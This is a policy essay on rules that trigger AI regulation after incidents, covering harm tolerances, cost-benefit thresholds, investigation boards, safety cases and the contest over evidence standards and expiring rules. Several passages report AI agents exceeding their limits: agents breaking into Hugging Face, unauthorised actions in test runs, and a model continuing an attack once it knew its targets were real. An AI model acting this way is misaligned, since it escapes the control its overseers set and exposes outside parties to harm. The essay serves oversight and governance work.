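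The remaining cause is that the rules treat a standing condition as an event. A standing condition is a continuing low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. Distress among chatbot users, if chatbots cause or worsen it, has no date of discovery from which to count 15 days. It also crosses borders all the time. A rule that requires a distinct incident would never be triggered by such harm, but one triggered whenever the harm exists would be triggered permanently, and officials would soon ignore it.

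### Triggers for harm that never stops

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances for standing conditions. An authority measures how common a harm normally is, decides how much change it will accept, and acts when the harm's rate, severity or distribution moves outside that range. They compare this to banks, which expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses rise above a set level. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

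One proposal is for developers and authorities to agree first on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously, and only then set tolerances. Banks followed this order too, since regulators could compare their losses only after agreeing on which kinds to record.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure different harms, so nobody can combine their figures or use them to say which company's product is safer. OpenAI has published the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 0.07 percent. Anthropic measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential for a conversation to leave users less able to think and act for themselves. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations it studied, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07 percent as also covering suicidal thoughts,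 although OpenAI counted signs of suicidal planning separately. A legal trigger would need very careful definitions, because even specialists can confuse these categories.

Another weakness of a tolerance based on change is that it treats the current level of harm as acceptable. Suppose an authority set the normal rate of possible psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent of weekly users and acted when it rose by a fifth, to 0.084 percent. With 800 million users, that would be a rise from 560,000 people to 672,000. But if the rate stayed the same while the number of users doubled, 1.12 million people would show these signs and the authority would not act. That may be reasonable if the chatbot merely attracts people who were already unwell, but not if it makes them ill, because it would then be harming twice as many people.

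An authority could avoid this by also setting a fixed ceiling, which would fit the "threshold crossings" that Gomez and colleagues list among their triggers. The ceiling should apply to harm that the chatbot causes, but outsiders can't estimate that harm without the companies' data. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting for the same reason: developers see most warning signs first and have the least incentive to disclose them.

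## How could an agreed AI specification respond to both kinds of signal?

Today's AI laws mostly specify when a company must report an incident, but not what anyone must do about the rule that failed. An agreed specification could fill that gap if its parties settled in advance how likely a hazard must be before they act, which depends on how burdensome the action is.

Suppose a rule costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a hazard is real, which has probability *p*. The rule prevents an expected loss of *pL*, so it is worth adopting when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. For a permanent rule that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, *p* must be above 2 percent. For a temporary measure that costs 0.1 and would prevent the same loss while in force, *p* need only be above 0.2 percent.

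Making a rule temporary doesn't lower the threshold by itself. If the permanent rule's burden and protection are spread evenly over ten years, a one-year version imposes a burden of 0.1 but prevents a loss of only 5, so the threshold stays at 2 percent. Weaker evidence is enough under either of two conditions, and both are often met just after an accident. Either the measure is narrow, so it imposes little burden for the protection it gives, or most of the danger falls in the months before somebody repairs the fault.

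The parties can also estimate the value of waiting for an investigation. Suppose a ten-year rule costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 50 if a hazard is real, which has a 10 percent chance. Adopting the rule for the full ten years loses 5 on average. If investigators can find out within a year whether the hazard is real, the parties can adopt the rule for the remaining nine years only if it is, and gain 3.6 on average before paying the investigators. A restriction during the first year is worth having if it costs less than the 0.5 it would prevent on average. The full rule would cost 1 for that year, so the restriction has to be narrower.

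An authority that acts on low probabilities will usually be wrong. If it acts on fifty warnings that each have a 2 percent chance of being right, it should expect about one to be real. Its responses to the other 49 will look foolish afterward, which is a good reason to choose measures that impose little burden and to let them expire.

### How much evidence is too much to ask?

The same arithmetic clarifies a dispute about regulating AI. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". That year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

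Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead people, as Challenger's nine successful flights did before the space shuttle exploded.

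Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

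Process rules usually have a small *C*, so a small *p* is enough to justify them. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies and also called for incident reporting, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

Parts of the case against the evidence-based camp are weaker. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unintended paperwork practically negligible without estimating it. They also compare calls for evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics around 1965, when researchers already had large studies of smokers' deaths. The comparison shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the evidence on AI is already as strong as the evidence on smoking was then.

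### A rule with four parts

A combined trigger rule could give vivid events and statistics different jobs. The time limits below are only illustrative.

| Part | What sets it off | What has to follow | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | One event on a short list | An independent body reports its first findings within 30 days | When the body publishes a finding on cause |
| Temporary restriction | The same event, if the chance of a repeat exceeds *C*/*L* | Developers stop the activity that investigators suspect | After 90 days, unless investigators explain in writing why it should continue |
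| Statistical review | A running count crosses its alarm line, or a continuing harm crosses a fixed ceiling | The parties decide within 180 days whether to revise the rule, and publish their reasons | When they publish the decision |
| Permanent change | A written finding on cause, from an investigation or a review | The parties vote on a revision that addresses the cause | The rule stays, with a review every five years |

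The parties would agree on the list before anything happened, so that publicity could neither add an event nor remove one. It might contain these:

- An AI system reaches computers or people outside the limits set for it.
- Somebody steals a model's weights.
- A model gives substantial help toward a weapon that could kill many people.
- A safeguard that the specification relies on fails, and somebody dies or is seriously injured.
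- A developer conceals any of these.

Accident investigation boards are the obvious model for the independent body. The NTSB is separate from the FAA and can't make rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but can reject them, so the locator equipment for airliners could wait from 2008 until after the Washington collision. An AI board's finding should therefore trigger a vote.

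In his slides on regulation after crises, Wiener distinguishes standing bodies like this from commissions that a government sets up after each disaster. A standing body already has staff and legal powers on the day of the accident, which matters when legislators are in a hurry.

In the written finding, investigators should explain what failed, whether the proposed rule would have prevented it, and whether the fault lies in the world model, the limit or the scope. They should also publish estimates of *p*, *C* and *L*. Some causes take years to establish, so a party that opposes any change could use the requirement for a finding to stall. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, investigators should have to publish the odds they give each plausible cause and let the parties vote on that basis.

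Kuran and Sunstein proposed "circuit breakers" for the American government with a similar aim. A committee of Congress would rank risks and have authority over both laws and spending. Agencies would have outsiders review their evidence and would weigh costs against benefits, and a public website would let anyone look up the odds of a hazard. Kuran and Sunstein also wanted to give more power to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews draft rules. They cite a proposal to make small children fly in their own safety seats as an example of what such checks can do. Analysts found that it would lead to more deaths because more families would drive, and this finding helped defeat it.

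Kuran and Sunstein believe these reforms would have stopped most of the safeguards proposed after TWA 800 and limited the Superfund law. But they applied the reforms to cases whose outcomes they already knew. Reviewers could have rejected the flawed chromosome study at Love Canal in 1980, but they couldn't have supplied the studies that were missing in 1978. The draft silica rule also sat at OIRA for two and a half years. Kuran and Sunstein want the office to draw attention to neglected risks as well as stop bad rules, but an office that can delay a rule needs a deadline for reviewing it.

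The deadlines and reviews in the table are a form of planned adaptation, in which regulators commit in advance to revisiting a rule and to gathering the evidence they will need. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules in 2010 and found that few regulators did this. One exception is the EPA, which reviews its air pollution limits every five years.

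### Finding the assumption that failed

Investigators will find the cause faster if developers have already written down why they think a system is safe. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In aviation or nuclear power, the argument can stand until the design changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it goes out of date faster for AI. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and a model may change without notice to the businesses that build on it.

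A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owners update using operating data. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli. Engineers attach a measurement to each important claim, such as "the test environment has no route to the internet", and weaken the claim when the measurement is evidence against it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses such data to estimate how far risk has moved from the level a regulator approved, just as a statistical alarm measures change from a fixed baseline.

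*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) shows how observations can strengthen or weaken a claim. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, *r* observations in favour and *s* against give a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), a disbelief of *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). For the claim that an agent stays within its task, five clean runs give a belief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.29. The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs, ten of which included unauthorised actions, give a belief of 0.90, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.02. A single confidence score would make the institute's result look better than the five clean runs, even though ten of its runs failed.

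These methods can't make up for missing data. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that evidence gathered during operation may be too thin to support the designers' initial confidence. The methods also don't connect well with proofs made before release, a gap that *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) tries to close. An agreed specification would need that connection, because the verifier's certificate is valid only as long as the world model is accurate.

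A safety case also gives people a disciplined way to use a vivid disaster as evidence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers used the incident to challenge one claim in Google DeepMind's safety case, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The incident didn't involve AI, but it showed what can happen when someone has privileged access and ordinary controls fail.

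AI companies have done little of this so far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that work on safety cases for AI alignment seldom treats them as a tool to be used throughout a system's life. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the framework could say more about what would make an update necessary. A numerical alarm line would define when an update is needed.

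### Germany in 2011

If Germany had agreed beforehand to investigate its own plants after any core melt abroad, the investigation would have begun in March 2011, as the real one did. But the temporary restriction would have been based on the suspected cause, flooding and loss of power, rather than on the reactors' age. Operators would have had a few weeks to show that their backup power could survive a flood, and only plants whose operators couldn't show this would have shut down.

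The actual three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors is harder to justify. At the lowest published cost, permanent closure made sense only if an accident was about ten times as likely as the highest estimate based on the world record. Roughly the same threshold applies to the three-month shutdown, because closing a reactor for three months instead of 21 years reduces the cost and the danger avoided in roughly the same proportion. In March 2011 a minister might have feared that the old plants were that dangerous. By May the Reactor Safety Commission's findings had made that level of danger unlikely for the kind of failure seen at Fukushima.

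The restriction would then have ended and the reactors could have restarted. But the commission lacked proof that four older ones could withstand the impact of even a small aircraft, so their owners would have had to supply it, strengthen the buildings or argue that neither was worth the cost. Some might have closed permanently, for a reason unrelated to the tsunami.

A statistical review would have started with coal. If the country had set one ceiling on expected deaths per unit of electricity for all fuels, any limit low enough to close the reactors would also have closed the coal plants. Parliament could still have ended nuclear power first because it gave extra weight to catastrophes, but it would have had to publish that weight and the deaths it expected from the replacement electricity. Bringing back the 2002 law would also have retired most of the oldest reactors within a couple of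 years, so the rule would mainly have changed the outcome for the newer ones.

### The breach of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly went beyond the limits set for them, so the breach would have been a listed event even though nobody was hurt. The intrusions in May would also have been listed events, but a duty to report doesn't help if nobody looks for them. So the specification would also have to require regular searches of test logs, with outsiders checking a random sample.

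The restriction would have covered every party's tests of capable agents with relaxed safeguards and some route to the internet. In reality, each company decided for itself what to pause. Nobody has published a good estimate of *L* for such an escape. To use invented figures, if stopping these tests for 90 days cost the industry $200 million and a serious escape would cost $20 billion, the restriction would be worthwhile when the chance of a serious escape in those 90 days was above 1 percent. After similar incidents at several companies, it would have been hard to argue confidently that the chance was lower.

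OpenAI's incident of 20 September would have fallen within those 90 days and given investigators a reason to extend the restriction. They would then have had to address two causes. The first, poor isolation, calls for a permanent standard for test environments. The second, a model continuing an attack after learning that its targets are real, calls for a limit on how often a model may do so before release. The rule would not have required a general halt to training unless investigators found that training itself was exposing outsiders, as the September incident suggests it sometimes did.

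### Chatbots and distress

A user's suicide can't be a listed event on its own, because at ordinary rates about 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would die that way each year. A death after a safeguard has failed could be. Adam Raine's parents allege such a failure, and their allegation would have been enough to start an investigation into how well the safeguards worked in long conversations. A restriction tied to this cause might have required the system to end long conversations and offer human help once it had flagged a risk of suicide. It would not have banned chatbots or left the companies to choose their own response.

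The specification would rely mainly on the statistical review. Companies would have to report from the start how many users they have, along with comparable rates of distress and failed safeguards. OpenAI published its first figures only in October 2025, after the lawsuits.

Those rates still wouldn't show whether chatbots cause the distress. To find out, a company could release each new version to a random half of its users a few weeks early and compare the two groups. Deaths are too rare for this comparison. A standard test would need about 157,000 suicides in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent difference, and it would take more than four years for that many to occur among ChatGPT's users. Signs of suicidal planning appear in the conversations of about 1.2 million users a week, so the same test could detect a 1 percent change in those signs within about a week.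 A rise could also mean that people felt freer to confide in the new version, so clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations to tell the difference.

The rule's result is therefore less definite here than in the other two cases. By late 2025 it would have led to an investigation, a narrow restriction and better data, but perhaps no permanent limit yet. All three tests also benefit from hindsight, since anyone listing events in late 2026 will include the ones that have just happened.

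### Will companies report?

A company that reports a listed event risks an investigation and perhaps a restriction, so it gains from hiding the event unless the penalty for hiding it, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds the cost of reporting. If a restriction would cost the company $50 million and outsiders would discover one hidden event in four, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, but California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million.

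Reputation and lawsuits add to the penalty, but the parties should also make honest reporting less risky. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. In an AI agreement, a company that reported an event promptly could face only the narrow restriction, while one that concealed it could lose permission to run the system at all, as happened to Cruise. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down. Companies could not follow that advice if test logs were compulsory.

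Companies can also stay just below a threshold, for instance by calling an escape a configuration error. Investigators rather than the company should therefore decide whether an event meets the definition, and the company should have to report borderline cases. Some companies will still game the rules, but an authority that learns of many events from whistleblowers or outside researchers and few from company reports will at least know that its counts are too low.

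### Who has the right to decide?

Investigators and statisticians are not elected, and frightened people have a right to demand a stricter rule. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted that parliament could tighten the nuclear law without new findings about German plants. Kuran and Sunstein answer that their reforms would leave voters free to choose risk policies but make it harder to base those choices on false information.

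An agreement can preserve that freedom by leaving value judgments to elected governments. They would choose the list, the ceilings and how much weight to give a catastrophe or harm to children, and investigators would apply those choices to the facts. Governments should also be able to overrule the investigators, but a sensible condition is that they vote twice, first on an immediate measure that expires and again after the investigators report the cause. This delays a popular demand by some months without blocking it.

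The specification should also limit developers' role. If rival companies are parties to it and each has a veto, the statistical review will produce reports but no revisions. A qualified majority of governments should be enough to tighten the rule.

### Should the rules expire?

The best-developed argument for expiry dates comes from financial law. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues that Congress passes most major financial laws during a crisis, when it knows least about the causes. Romano adds that Congress adopts existing proposals, and that the American system makes the resulting laws very hard to repeal. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one costly audit requirement. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial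 Regulation*, a draft Romano circulated in 2025, finds that heavy media attention before such laws gives legislators an incentive to pass laws with a larger impact.

Romano proposes that crisis laws lapse after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Each law would state how to judge its results. A panel of independent experts would recommend repeal, renewal or revision, and the recommendation would go to a vote automatically if the responsible committees did nothing. She points out that 35 American states adopted similar reviews for their agencies in the 1970s. As a result, the states improved how some agencies worked but abolished no major ones. She concedes that studies of these reviews are few and mostly qualitative.

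Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, fears the opposite failure. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while banks are few and well funded. A crisis briefly allows politicians to organise the investors and pass a reform. Then public attention fades, regulators apply the law half-heartedly and industry gradually weakens it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and thinks it usually removes a law's flaws quickly, with or without an expiry date. On this view, an automatic expiry gives industry its best chance to undo the reform, because it comes after the public has stopped paying attention.

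Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby hard on financial law, in quiet times as well as crises. She adds that a public vote in Congress is harder to capture than an agency's technical decisions. She argues that an open review should help Coffee's side if he is right that industry weakens laws through the agencies.

For AI, Coffee's description of the interests fits better. A few very rich companies would pay for the rules, and the people protected are mostly scattered users who don't know they are at risk, much like workers who breathe silica. But leaving out an expiry date doesn't protect a rule either. Neither the miners' silica limit nor the 2024 soot limit had one, and the government has tried to loosen the first and have a court strike down the second.

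The two arguments apply to different kinds of measure. A restriction adopted within weeks of an event rests on a guess about the cause, so it should lapse unless somebody renews it. A permanent rule adopted after a finding on cause rests on better evidence, so it should stay in force unless the parties vote to change it. Romano's criteria, independent panel and compulsory vote would improve its five-year review. Industry would then have to win an open vote to weaken the rule and could not wait for it to expire.
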